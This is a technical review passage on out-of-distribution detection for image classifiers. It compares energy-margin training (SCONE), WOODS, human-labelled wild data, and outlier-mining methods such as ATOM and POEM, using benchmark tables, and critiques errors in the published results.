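Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached an accuracy of 95%. When they tested it on images of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. People can easily tell cats from dogs, and so can a network trained to do so. This network's training did not require it to learn the difference, because cats were the only furry, four-legged animals in the training data.

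Researchers call this feature collapse. The compression that Yang and colleagues found in classifiers trained on a single kind of image is probably a milder form of the same effect.

Under the two-distance condition, the dogs are at almost zero distance from the ID data, so no margin can exclude them. Forcing the cats' energy below η also forces the dogs' energy below it. Energy and Mahalanobis distance fail together here because both are calculated from the same features.

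To estimate how much information features retain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of known outliers, using labels that no real detector has in advance. They tested it on further examples and called the remaining error, one minus the classifier's AUROC, irreducible. This error was above 5% on a difficult collection of unfamiliar classes, even for the largest version of DINOv2, an image model pretrained on data from across the internet. "Irreducible" is too strong, because the test only measures how well a straight boundary separates the features. A curved boundary might do better, so the true limit could be lower.

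Information can also be lost between the features and the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the classifier should give each country equal probability when shown that side. Outlier Exposure, a popular method, trains classifiers to give equal probabilities on outliers as well. If the outliers are poker chips, the detector gives a poker chip and the common side of a coin the same score, although they look quite different. Energy-bounded learning avoids this mistake because its optimal energy depends only on q, not on how certain the classifier is about the country.

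### Better measurements and better features

If the inputs overlap, the remedy is to measure something else. For example, a second sensor, such as a thermal camera, might also separate cyclists from deer by two standard deviations, with errors independent of the first sensor's. Together, the sensors would separate the two groups by 2√2, or about 2.83, standard deviations. The lowest possible FPR95 would then fall from 36% to 12%, which no change to the margin could achieve.

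If the distributions overlap only in the features, the photographs still contain the information needed to tell them apart, and the network has to learn to extract it. Pretraining on many more classes helps, because a network that has learned to tell dog breeds apart is less likely to confuse dogs with cats. Li and colleagues compared models of many sizes and found that detection improved with scale, but slowly for outliers that resemble the training data.

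Adding known outliers to the training data can also produce the missing features, but only those needed to distinguish these outliers from the other classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

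Choosing among features the network already has is also hard. Li and colleagues used outliers to choose the most useful directions of the features and kept only those, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection of outliers made detection worse on others.

WOODS and SCONE may have an advantage here, because they adjust the whole network on wild data. If dogs appear in those data, training can lower the loss by learning features that separate dogs from cats. The limit set by the original features then no longer applies, but the limits set by the photographs and by α still do.

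### A price for each kind of error

Where errors are unavoidable, the company can decide which ones it prefers. Let c_out be the cost of accepting an outlier and c_in the cost of rejecting an ID input. Rejecting an input is the cheaper choice when

(1 − q) · c_out > q · c_in

In the Gaussian example with d = 2 and 10% outliers, different rules give these results:

| Rule | Threshold | ID data rejected | Outliers accepted |
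|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of ID data | 1.645 | 5% | 36% |
| Both errors cost the same | 2.10 | 2% | 54% |
| Accepting an outlier costs ten times as much | 0.95 | 17% | 15% |
| Accept at most 5% of outliers | 0.36 | 36% | 5% |

All four rules rank inputs in the same order. The usual practice of accepting 95% of in-distribution data implies a particular weight for the error of accepting an outlier, but hardly anyone calculates that weight.

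Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, start from the cap on accepted outliers instead. They note that on a CIFAR-10 benchmark, the usual threshold accepted between 32% and 91% of outliers, depending on the method and the data. Their system accepts as much ID data as possible while keeping the share of accepted outliers below a cap such as 5%, and it learns about the outliers from people while in use:

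1. The system begins by rejecting everything. A person labels every rejected input as ID or outlier.
2. For each accepted input, the system asks for a label with a fixed probability p. If p is 10%, each outlier found in this way counts as ten in the estimate of the error, because the system will have missed about nine others like it.
3. After collecting enough new outliers, the system learns a new score by minimising β times the share of outliers accepted minus the share of ID data accepted. The number β is the price of an accepted outlier.
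4. It then discards the threshold learned in step 3 and calculates a safer one. This is the most lenient threshold at which the estimated share of accepted outliers, plus an allowance for sampling error, stays below the cap.

Yamada and colleagues prove that, once the system has collected enough labelled outliers, a slightly modified version stays below the cap with high probability as long as the distributions do not change. On standard benchmarks it accepted more ID data than systems with a fixed score under the same cap. The guarantee holds even when ID data and outliers overlap, but the detector may then have to reject much of the ID data. In the last row of the table, a cap of 5% requires rejecting more than a third of it.

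The method, which wasn't designed for snowy cars, uses a fixed collection gathered before deployment to estimate the share of ID data that the system accepts. It learns only from inputs that people label as outliers, so marking a rejected snowy car as familiar doesn't make the system any more likely to accept the next one.

### Labels on wild inputs

Two later projects led by Haoyue Bai, the first author of the SCONE paper, use human labels for both detection and generalisation. The first, *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024), selects a small number of wild inputs for a person to assign to a known class or to none. A snowy car labelled "car" becomes a training example for the classifier, and a deer labelled "none" becomes one for the detector. SCONE has to infer this distinction from closeness to the ID data.

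To choose the inputs, the method first trains a classifier on ID data. For each wild input, it calculates how fitting the input to its predicted label would change the classifier's weights. It subtracts the average change for ID data, then finds the single direction along which the differences for the wild inputs are largest overall. An input's score is the square of its difference along this direction. ID inputs tend to have low scores because fitting them would change the weights in much the same way as fitting the training data.

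The experiments used CIFAR-10 as ID data, noisy copies of such photographs as shifted data, and pictures of textures as outliers, in the same proportions as SCONE's main experiments:

| Labels | How the method chose the inputs | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SCONE) | – | 85.6% | 37.2% |
| 100 | Closest to the edge of the ID data | 85.1% | 41.7% |
| 100 | Highest scores | 86.6% | 22.2% |
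| 500 | Highest scores | 90.0% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | At random | 89.2% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Highest scores | 90.3% | 4.9% |
| 2,000 | Highest scores | 91.1% | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from having labels at all, since labelling 1,000 randomly chosen inputs already cut FPR95 from 37% to under 10%. Choosing the inputs by their energy did slightly worse, with an FPR95 of 10.9%. The comparison with SCONE does not isolate the effect of labels, though, because the newer method also gives the detector its own output instead of using the energy.

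The most ambiguous inputs were the least useful. For the second row of the table, Bai, Du and colleagues took the 100 inputs whose scores were closest to a threshold that accepts about 95% of ID data. Of these, 44 were ID, 50 were shifted and only 6 were outliers, so the detector had few examples of what to reject. The 100 inputs with the highest scores consisted of 57 shifted inputs and 43 outliers.

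The second project, *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024), deliberately looks for such a balance. It asks for labels in what it calls the maximum disambiguation region, where shifted inputs and outliers are about equally common. Labels are most informative there because the two kinds are hardest to tell apart without them. *AHA* finds the region with a noisy binary search. A few labels at one score suggest which kind is more common there, and therefore in which direction to search next. The search is called noisy because so few labels can suggest the wrong direction. With a few hundred labels, *AHA* reports much better results on both tasks than methods without human help.

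Both projects address uncertainty about whether an input is shifted or an outlier. The labels can also lead the network to learn features it lacked, but they cannot lower the limit set by the density ratio. Textures look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, so the low error rates in the table do not show how well labels would work on a brown blur in the fog. People labelling such photographs would probably disagree too.

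## Experiments that vary the margin

The theory does not determine how wide a margin a real network needs or how much that margin reduces detection. Bai and colleagues tested this by training the same network on the same mixture of data eight times, changing only η.

### The set-up

The ID data are CIFAR-10 photographs. Half of the training photographs keep their labels, and the other half go into the wild data unlabelled. The shifted data are CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, and the outliers are pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The wild data are 50% noisy photographs, 10% house numbers and 40% clean photographs. *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (2024), a later theoretical study, uses the same kind of three-part mixture. The network is a 40-layer Wide ResNet, a fairly small image classifier. It has already been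 trained on CIFAR-10 and trains for another 100 epochs.

After training, Bai and colleagues reset the detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of the ID test data. A network could satisfy η = −10 just by adding the same constant to all its logits, but the threshold would then shift by the same amount, leaving FPR95, AUROC and the labels unchanged. The energies of ID photographs did shift, from a centre of about −5 without a margin to about −16 with one, but any change in the test results means that the network ranks or labels the inputs differently.

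The test outliers always come from the same collection as the outliers in the wild data, so the experiments don't show how well the detector would reject a new kind of outlier.

### Eight margins

| η | Shifted accuracy | ID accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC | Wild data marked OUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76% | 94.86% | 2.11% | 0.995 | 58.5% |
| −0.1 | 53.24% | 94.87% | 2.16% | 0.995 | 58.3% |
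| −0.5 | 54.22% | 94.85% | 2.31% | 0.995 | 58.2% |
| −1 | 55.55% | 94.88% | 2.56% | 0.995 | 57.5% |
| −2 | 58.47% | 95.00% | 3.19% | 0.994 | 55.5% |
| −10 | 84.69% | 94.65% | 10.86% | 0.978 | 17.3% |
| −20 | 84.57% | 94.81% | 19.04% | 0.963 | 16.2% |
| −50 | 84.56% | 94.83% | 19.24% | 0.963 | 16.2% |

Shifted accuracy rises by less than six points as η goes from 0 to −2, then by 26 points between −2 and −10. Widening the margin beyond −10 nearly doubles FPR95 while shifted accuracy stays level. ID accuracy barely changes across the eight networks, so tests on clean photographs alone could not distinguish them.

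The last column gives a rough idea of what happened to the noisy photographs. The share of wild data marked OUT is

0.4 · (share of ID data rejected) + 0.5 · (share of shifted data rejected) + 0.1 · (share of outliers rejected)

Suppose the detector uses the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID data. With η = 0 it rejects about 98% of the house numbers, so it must also reject about 93% of the noisy photographs to reach the total of 58.5% of the wild data. With η = −10 it rejects 89% of the house numbers and 17.3% of the wild data, which means it rejects only about 13% of the noisy photographs. If Bai and colleagues instead used a threshold at an energy of zero, these estimates would differ somewhat. But because noisy photographs make up half of the wild data, the detector could still not have rejected more than 35% of them at η = −10.

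Shifted accuracy understates this change because it also counts the labels of rejected inputs. By the estimates above, a system would accept and correctly label at most 7% of the noisy photographs with no margin, and at least 72% with η = −10.

### Repair and net gain

An ordinary classifier, trained with cross-entropy on clean photographs and no wild data, classifies 75.05% of the noisy photographs correctly. Training with WOODS lowers this shifted accuracy, and Bai and colleagues measure the 32-point rise they emphasise from the lower WOODS figure.

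| Training | Shifted accuracy | ID accuracy | FPR95 on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the energy score | 75.05% | 94.84% | 35.59% |
| Energy-bounded learning on wild data | 20.74% | 90.22% | 0.86% |
| WOODS | 52.76% | 94.86% | 2.11% |
| SCONE, η = −10 | 84.69% | 94.65% | 10.86% |

Training without a margin lowered accuracy on shifted data by 22 points. Adding the margin recovered those points and gained almost 10 more, so about 70% of the improvement only reversed the earlier loss. On detection, adding the margin lost about nine of the 33 points that WOODS had gained.

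Energy-bounded learning also creates an energy gap, through its two limits, but it did far worse on noisy photographs. It treats wild data as outliers and directly penalises low energy in them, which pushes the noisy photographs away from the clean ones. Where the method places the shifted data matters more than whether it creates a gap.

The net gain of 10 points also has causes other than the margin. SCONE trains on unlabelled noisy photographs, which neither the ordinary classifier nor the three generalisation methods in the comparison see. Those three methods reached between 77% and 79%. Bai and colleagues did not include a method that adapts a classifier to unlabelled noisy photographs without also training a detector, which would have been a closer comparison. The comparison favours the ordinary classifier in one respect, because it learned from labels for all of CIFAR-10, while SCONE's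 labelled set contained half.

### Which baseline "improves both" refers to

Bai and colleagues conclude that their method improves both generalisation and detection, but whether it does depends on what it is compared with and which outliers are used. They repeated the experiment with four more outlier collections: Textures, Places365 (photographs of places), and the cropped and resized versions of LSUN (scenes), called LSUN-C and LSUN-R. The ordinary classifier's shifted accuracy is 75.05% in every row because it is trained without outliers.

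| Outliers | Shifted accuracy, WOODS | Shifted accuracy, SCONE | FPR95, ordinary with energy | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 52.8% | 84.7% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
| LSUN-C | 76.9% | 84.6% | 8.3% | 1.8% | 10.2% |
| Places365 | 54.6% | 85.2% | 40.1% | 30.5% | 37.6% |
| Textures | 83.1% | 85.6% | 52.8% | 39.1% | 37.2% |
| LSUN-R | 78.8% | 80.3% | 27.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
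| Average | 69.2% | 84.1% | 32.9% | 14.8% | 19.3% |

Compared to ordinary training with the energy score, SCONE improves both measures on four of the five collections, but on LSUN-C its FPR95 is two points worse. ViM, a detector that combines an ordinary classifier's features and logits without retraining it, has a lower FPR95 on LSUN-C than either, at 5.9%.

Compared with WOODS, SCONE improves both shifted accuracy and detection on only one of the five collections, Textures, by about two points each. On the other four, the margin raises shifted accuracy but makes detection somewhat worse. SCONE also improved both in a smaller test on handwritten digits, where shifted accuracy rose from 88.1% to 96.5% and FPR95 fell from 0.19% to 0.02%.

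Even on Textures, SCONE has an FPR95 of 37.2%, far worse than the 15.0% from applying Mahalanobis distance to the ordinary classifier. For rejecting textures alone, it would be better to keep the ordinary classifier and change the score. On house numbers, Mahalanobis distance reaches 12.9%, so SCONE's advantage over it is two points, compared with 25 over the energy score.

The effect of WOODS on accuracy under shift also varies widely with the outliers in the mixture. With house numbers or Places365, accuracy falls more than 20 points below that of ordinary training. With the other three collections it is higher than ordinary training, although the noise and its share of the mixture are the same. Bai and colleagues do not explain this difference. A tight boundary therefore does not always reduce accuracy on shifted data, and how much accuracy a wider margin recovers depends on which outliers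 are present.

### Two problems in the published tables

The captions for the main comparison by Bai and colleagues and for Textures and LSUN-R reverse the shares of shifted data and outliers given in the text. The captions are almost certainly wrong, because SCONE's results for house numbers in the main comparison, 84.69% and 10.86%, are identical to those in a separate experiment at 50% shifted data and 10% outliers. At 10% shifted data, that experiment has a shifted accuracy of 78.27%.

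Several baseline results for Places365 look like copying errors. Two detectors, the largest softmax probability and ODIN, have identical FPR95 and AUROC. The entry for ViM repeats its result for house numbers, and the entry for Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images, repeats its result for Textures. The ViM entry matters most because, if its FPR95 of 21.95% were right, a detector that needs no retraining would beat both WOODS and SCONE on Places365 by a wide margin. If the entry is a copy, the true figure is unknown. The WOODS and SCONE results do not have this problem.

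### Changing the share of shifted data

If the margin works by protecting shifted inputs from the training objective, it should have nothing to do when the wild data contain none. Bai and colleagues kept house numbers at 10% of the mixture and varied the share of noisy photographs:

| Shifted share of wild data | Shifted accuracy, WOODS | Shifted accuracy, SCONE | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
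| 0% | 76.44% | 76.52% | 1.18% | 1.60% |
| 10% | 73.65% | 78.27% | 1.47% | 10.61% |
| 20% | 65.55% | 80.70% | 2.19% | 9.97% |
| 50% | 52.76% | 84.69% | 2.11% | 10.86% |
| 90% | 52.84% | 86.18% | 1.80% | 13.68% |

When the mixture contains no noisy photographs, the margin has no benefit. As their share grows, WOODS becomes worse at labelling them and SCONE becomes better. This is good evidence that the margin helps by making use of the shifted data in the mixture, not by making a classifier more robust in general.

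The width of the margin in the first row is less clear. The caption gives η = −10 for the experiment, but according to the text, Bai and colleagues selected η separately for each mixture. Their selection rule depends on a drop in the share marked OUT, and with no shifted data there should be little or no drop. If the rule led to a narrow margin in that row, the match with WOODS would be partly automatic. The rise in FPR95 from 1.60% to 10.61% between the first two rows would fit a change from a narrow margin to a wider one, although the noisy photographs could also have caused it.

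A larger share of shifted data gives those data more weight in the objective, which is a more likely reason for WOODS getting worse than the more severe shift that Bai and colleagues suggest. The noise on each photograph stays the same as the share grows.

Protecting noisy photographs from damage would only keep accuracy near its starting level, so it can't explain SCONE's rise to 86%. Bai and colleagues point to the features, where noisy and clean photographs lie closer together after training with a margin. Including noisy photographs in training may also help by itself. A Wide ResNet rescales its internal signals using averages over its training batches, and noisy photographs in those batches could shift the averages to suit noisy inputs. A control that included the noisy photographs in the batches but left them out of the loss would separate this effect from that of the margin.

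The second row matters for companies whose inputs seldom shift. When noisy photographs make up 10% of the data, the margin improves accuracy on them by less than five points over WOODS, but it raises FPR95 by nine points, almost as much as when they make up half.

### Nineteen kinds of corruption

Gaussian noise turns out to be the most favourable case. Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with 19 artificial corruptions, always with house numbers as the outliers, and it produced the largest gain over WOODS of all of them. Here are six of the 19, with the average over all:

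| Corruption | Shifted accuracy, WOODS | Shifted accuracy, SCONE | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.8% | 84.7% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
| Frosted glass | 38.2% | 69.3% | 1.6% | 12.8% |
| Zoom blur | 69.2% | 90.9% | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| Snow | 88.1% | 90.9% | 2.4% | 13.2% |
| Defocus blur | 94.8% | 94.9% | 0.9% | 11.2% |
| Fog | 94.7% | 94.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Average of all 19 | 81.7% | 90.3% | 1.6% | 7.6% |

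The gain exceeds 15 points for six corruptions (four kinds of noise, frosted glass and zoom blur) and is below one point for eight others. Those eight include fog, brightness and contrast, which hardly affect the network's labels even without a margin, so there is little room for improvement.

For artificial snow, the nearest case to the snowy cars, the margin adds less than three points of accuracy but raises FPR95 by almost 11 points. The trade-off looks worse for defocus blur, where accuracy rises by a tenth of a point and FPR95 by ten points. These figures may understate the margin's benefit. WOODS labels almost 95% of the blurred photographs correctly, but its detector may reject most of them, and shifted accuracy would not show this. The share of blurred photographs that each detector accepts would settle the question, but the published results for the corruptions do not include it.

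### Larger photographs, paintings and sketches

On ImageNet-100, which contains photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the pattern is the same but FPR95 rises more. The shifted data again have Gaussian noise, and the outliers are plants from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Compared with WOODS, SCONE raises shifted accuracy from 44.5% to 65.3%, FPR95 from 10.5% to 27.1%, and ID accuracy slightly, from 86.5% to 87.6%. Bai and colleagues give no result for ordinary training here, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 21-point gain in shifted accuracy is a recovery of accuracy lost under WOODS.

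PACS tests a more natural kind of shift. It contains the same seven classes as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the usual test asks a classifier to label a style that was missing from its labelled training data. SCONE averages 86.4%, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training and 86.3% for the best of 13 methods made for generalisation. Its lead over ordinary training comes almost entirely from cartoons:

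| Style | Ordinary training | SCONE | SCONE's FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 88.1% | 88.5% | 1.7% |
| Cartoon | 77.9% | 83.8% | 0.6% |
| Photo | 97.8% | 96.2% | 2.6% |
| Sketch | 79.1% | 77.3% | 17.8% |

SCONE can handle paintings and cartoons about as well as specialised methods, and it also detects outliers well except on sketches. There is no version without the margin for comparison, so these results cannot show that the margin is the reason.

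### Data that change over time

The shift is fixed in all these experiments. Temp-SCONE, by Naiknaware and colleagues, trains on one period after another, keeps the energy margin, and adds a penalty when the network's confidence changes too much from one period to the next. The penalty requires the shifted images as a separate set, whereas SCONE needs only an unsorted mixture.

Naiknaware and colleagues tested the penalty on CLEAR, photographs from ten successive periods, and on Yearbook, portraits of American high school students spanning about a century. They added noise or blur to create the shifted data, and they present the results as curves, without tables. On CLEAR with added noise and Places365 as the outliers, a convolutional network labelled the noisy photographs better with the penalty than with SCONE alone, but its detection results were mixed. A vision transformer, a newer type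 of image network, improved on both clean and noisy photographs, and one version of the penalty also gave it the lowest FPR95 in the later periods. η does not vary in these tests, so they measure the effect of the penalty, not of the margin.

The published figures come from a different experiment, in which the network moves through four unrelated collections. For the convolutional network, with Gaussian noise, LSUN-C as the outliers and one version of the penalty, they are:

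| Collection | ID accuracy, SCONE / Temp-SCONE | Shifted accuracy, SCONE / Temp-SCONE | FPR95, SCONE / Temp-SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% / 93.4% | 59.6% / 59.5% | 4.2% / 4.4% |
| Imagenette | 5.0% / 5.2% | 7.0% / 7.2% | 45.2% / 49.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 75.4% / 74.6% | 48.0% / 47.5% | 22.5% / 27.6% |
| STL-10 | 47.5% / 47.0% | 33.1% / 33.6% | 17.0% / 20.8% |

The penalty brings no benefit here, and Naiknaware and colleagues say as much: it assumes gradual change, and these collections have no continuity.

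They also take the collapse on Imagenette after CIFAR-10 as evidence that SCONE performs poorly on new domains. But an ID accuracy of 5% is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, which suggests that the labels are mismatched. Most of Imagenette's classes, such as chain saws and parachutes, have no counterpart in CIFAR-10. The exceptions are garbage trucks and a breed of dog. CINIC-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10, and accuracy returns to 75% on it. STL-10 has nine of the ten classes but numbers them differently, and its accuracy is between the other two. We would expect this pattern if the network still predicts CIFAR-10's labels. If so, the collapse on Imagenette is weak evidence about covariate shift and should not count against the margin.

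In the first row, SCONE's shifted accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 is 59.6%, far below the 84.6% that Bai and colleagues report with the same outliers, but its FPR95 is also lower, at 4.2% instead of 10.2%. These results resemble those at narrow margins in the original sweep. Temp-SCONE's published training procedure puts η in the wild term instead of in the limit on ID data, so the two versions of SCONE may not impose the same margin.

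The vision transformer's ID accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 83.16% with SCONE and with both versions of Temp-SCONE, regardless of which outliers the wild data contain. Training on wild data seems to have hardly changed this network, so its results don't test the effect of the margin either.

### A vision-language model without a margin

Naiknaware and Sekeh (2026), in *T-QPM*, moved from small classifiers to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared feature space. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short description of each class. Their method leaves CLIP unchanged and adds up four scores:

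- how well the image matches the description of some known class
- how closely its pattern of matches resembles that of ID images from the same period
- how well the image's caption matches the class descriptions, which counts against it
- how closely the caption's pattern of matches resembles that of ID images, which also counts against it

Training adjusts only two of the weights in this sum. One of them is called η, but it is unrelated to the energy margin. The method penalises any difference between the score of a clean image and that of a blurred or compressed copy, rather than forcing ID data to lie well inside a boundary. This penalty has the same purpose as SCONE's margin and is more direct, but it requires a matched pair of images, which an engineer can make for blur but not for real snow.

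The baseline is DPM, an earlier detector that uses the first two scores. On CLEAR100, a version of CLEAR with 100 classes, and with everyday photographs from the COCO collection as outliers, the results in the first and last of the ten periods were:

| Measurement | DPM, first | DPM, last | T-QPM, first | T-QPM, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 41.5% | 47.7% | 13.6% | 20.5% |
| AUROC | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.974 | 0.956 |
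| Accuracy on blurred images | 93.5% | 92.4% | 93.2% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on compressed images | 91.6% | 93.2% | 96.2% | 99.2% |

T-QPM is a much better detector than DPM throughout. Naiknaware and Sekeh also say that it deteriorates more slowly. That is true here of AUROC but not of FPR95, which worsens by 6.9 points for T-QPM and 6.2 for DPM. When they removed the penalty on differences between clean and corrupted copies, FPR95 rose from 10.3% to 19.6%. The size of that effect is uncertain, because in their main comparison they report an FPR95 of 17.4% for the full method on what appears to be the same test.

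The accuracy results are harder to accept. According to the paper's formulas, the labels depend only on the unchanged CLIP model and the class descriptions. The two trained weights affect the detection score but not the labels, so the training cannot explain why T-QPM classifies better than DPM. Oddly, accuracy in the last period is higher on compressed images (99.2%) than on clean ones (97.8%). On CLEAR10, the version with ten classes, DPM is slightly more accurate on blurred images in all ten periods.

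T-QPM imposes no energy margin, and Naiknaware and Sekeh do not compare it with SCONE. Their results show that a detector built on a larger pretrained model can stay fairly accurate as data change, but they do not show whether a margin would help such a model.

### Orchards

There appears to be no published test of SCONE on data from a working deployment, or of its margin on a large current model. The closest test on field photographs is in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), which trained a classifier on 15,675 orchard photographs to recognise four apple diseases and healthy leaves. Shah describes SCONE but reports no results for it. The study includes WOODS and energy-bounded learning, which has a different kind of margin.

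Shah tested the detectors on cars, textures and flowers, and chose flowers as the outliers that look most like leaves. The training outliers came from ImageNet-O and the test flowers from another collection, so Shah's experiment, unlike the SCONE experiments, tests a detector on outliers it has not trained on.

| Method | ID accuracy | FPR95 on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with the energy score | 93.4% | 99.6% |
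| WOODS | 91.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy-bounded learning | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| A sixth class for outliers | 94.4% | 0.1% |

Energy-bounded learning did far better than WOODS, but it was trained on labelled outliers, whereas WOODS was trained on an unlabelled mixture. The sixth class used the same labelled outliers as energy-bounded learning and detected almost every flower without an energy margin. Shah treats it as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking. Similarly, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a plain two-way classifier detected outliers on CIFAR-10 about as well as energy-bounded learning.

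Shah also found that training under constraints, a technique SCONE shares with WOODS, became unstable on this moderately large photograph set. An engineer trying SCONE in an orchard might have to address that instability before considering the width of the margin. The test set has no separate group of leaves photographed under new conditions, such as rain or evening light, so the study cannot show how any of these methods affects accuracy under such shifts.

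## The case for a boundary close to the data

SCONE keeps the boundary away from the ID data to leave room for shifted inputs. Other research aims for a boundary close to the ID data, so that outliers resembling ID inputs fall outside it. The usual method is to train on outliers that are close to the ID data.

### Why easy outliers add little

Suppose a photograph's features are a single number. Sunny cars lie between 0 and 1, a snowy car is at 1.5 and a deer is at 3. If every training outlier is at 10 or beyond, any threshold between 1 and 10 separates the training data perfectly. A threshold of 2 rejects the deer and a threshold of 6 accepts it, but both fit the training data equally well. A thousand more outliers beyond 10 would not change this, but a single outlier at 4 would rule out every threshold above 4.

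Energy-bounded learning has the same weakness, because outliers stop affecting the network once their energy is above m_out. In *POEM*, Ming, Fan and Li (2022) tripled the number of randomly chosen outliers when training this way on CIFAR-100. Training took 8.9 hours instead of 5, but the average FPR95 fell only from 19.25% to 19.19%.

### Mining a large pool

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, select hard outliers from a large pool. Their network has an extra class for outliers, and the probability of that class is the outlier score. Each epoch of training has four steps:

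1. Draw 400,000 pictures at random from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. Score them with the current network and sort them from the most familiar to the least.
3. Skip a share q at the familiar end and take the next 100,000.
4. Train on these pictures and the ID data.

The training method also alters some of the chosen outliers slightly to fool the detector, as a defence against attacks. Mining outliers instead of choosing them randomly, with the same training otherwise, reduced average FPR95 from 2.65% to 1.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.50% to 32.30% on CIFAR-100.

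The best outliers were not always the hardest. This table gives FPR95 on unaltered outliers for three collections of ID data:

| Share skipped, q | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| 0.125 | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 0.25 | 1.36% | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| 0.5 | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 0.75 | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result for CIFAR-100 at q = 0 to near-duplicates of the ID data in the pool. Training on these images as outliers pushes the network to reject ID inputs. q = 0 worked best for all three datasets when the pool was drawn from ImageNet, which has far fewer near-duplicates.

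Shifted inputs in the pool would cause the same problem. The mining rule uses only the score, so a photograph of a car in snow would probably rank near the familiar end of the list.

### Fewer ID samples, many more outliers

Chen and colleagues also analyse a simple model in which the ID data form a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in each dimension. When d is large, nearly all of the cloud lies about σ√d from its centre. If we ignore the allowance for attacks, almost all outliers lie more than σ√d + σγ from the centre, where γ measures the gap between the two groups. The detector accepts everything inside a ball, so it has to learn the ball's centre and radius.

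The estimated centre must be within about σγ of the true centre. The average of n ID samples is off by about σ√(d/n), so an engineer needs roughly d/γ² samples. If outliers surround the cloud on a sphere, the engineer can start from a rougher average and move the centre until no outlier is too close to it, which takes only about d/γ⁴ ID samples. With d = 10,000 and γ² = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of ID samples needed falls from 1,000 to 100.

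The drawback of this saving is that the bound on the number of outliers grows as exp(Cγ⁴) for some constant C. If C were 1, the bound in the example would be about 10⁴³. An outlier can show that a proposed centre is wrong only if it lies on one small part of the sphere, and the theorem allows outliers to be scarce there. If the outliers cover the sphere evenly, the engineer can average them, and about d/(ν²γ²) are enough, where ν is the share of the pool that lies on the sphere. With ν = 10%, that is 100,000 outliers in the example.

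The rest of the pool consists of distant outliers and some stray ID data. Without mining, the distant outliers fit almost any centre, while the ID data count against the right one. In the proof, mining keeps only pictures whose distance from the rough centre falls within a certain band, which removes most of both groups. This agrees with the experiments in which skipping the most familiar pictures helped. The model contains no shifted data, but any that fell in that band would count as outliers.

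### Choosing outliers by posterior sampling

A detector that always mines outliers with its current best estimate of the boundary may keep picking them from the same region, so POEM adds some randomness. It estimates f(x), the log-odds that picture x is an outlier, as a weighted sum of the picture's features, and gives the picture a boundary score of −|f(x)|. This score is highest when f(x) is zero, where the picture is as likely to be ID as an outlier.

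The right weights are unknown, so POEM maintains a Gaussian distribution over plausible ones, using Bayesian linear regression. Before each epoch, it draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and selects the 50,000 pictures with the highest boundary scores from a pool of 400,000. It trains the network on these pictures with the energy-bounded objective of Liu and colleagues, then updates the distribution. Different draws place the boundary differently where it is uncertain, so this strategy, called Thompson sampling or posterior sampling, explores more of the pool.

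| Choice of outliers | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, energy-bounded | 4.62% | 19.25% |
| Hardest first, extra class | 4.38% | 19.96% |
| POEM | 2.54% | 15.14% |

The middle row is ATOM without the defence against attacks. POEM leads it by about five points on CIFAR-100, partly because of the training objective. POEM with an extra class for outliers had an FPR95 of 17.11%, so the choice of outliers accounts for about three of the five points.

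Ming and colleagues support the method with a theorem about two Gaussian clouds, ID data centred at μ and outliers at −μ, both with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. The classifier averages n samples from each cloud and takes half the difference as its direction θ. Its error rate depends on μ·θ/(σ‖θ‖), the number of standard deviations from each centre to the boundary. If the average of |f(x)| over the chosen outliers is at most ε, then with high probability

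μ·θ/(σ‖θ‖) ≥ (‖μ‖² − σ^(1/2)‖μ‖^(3/2) − σ²ε/2) / (2√(σ²(d + 1/σ)/n + ‖μ‖²))

A smaller ε raises the right-hand side, so the guarantee improves as the outliers get closer to the boundary. But this only compares mined outliers with each other. The same derivation gives a bound about twice as high for random outliers.

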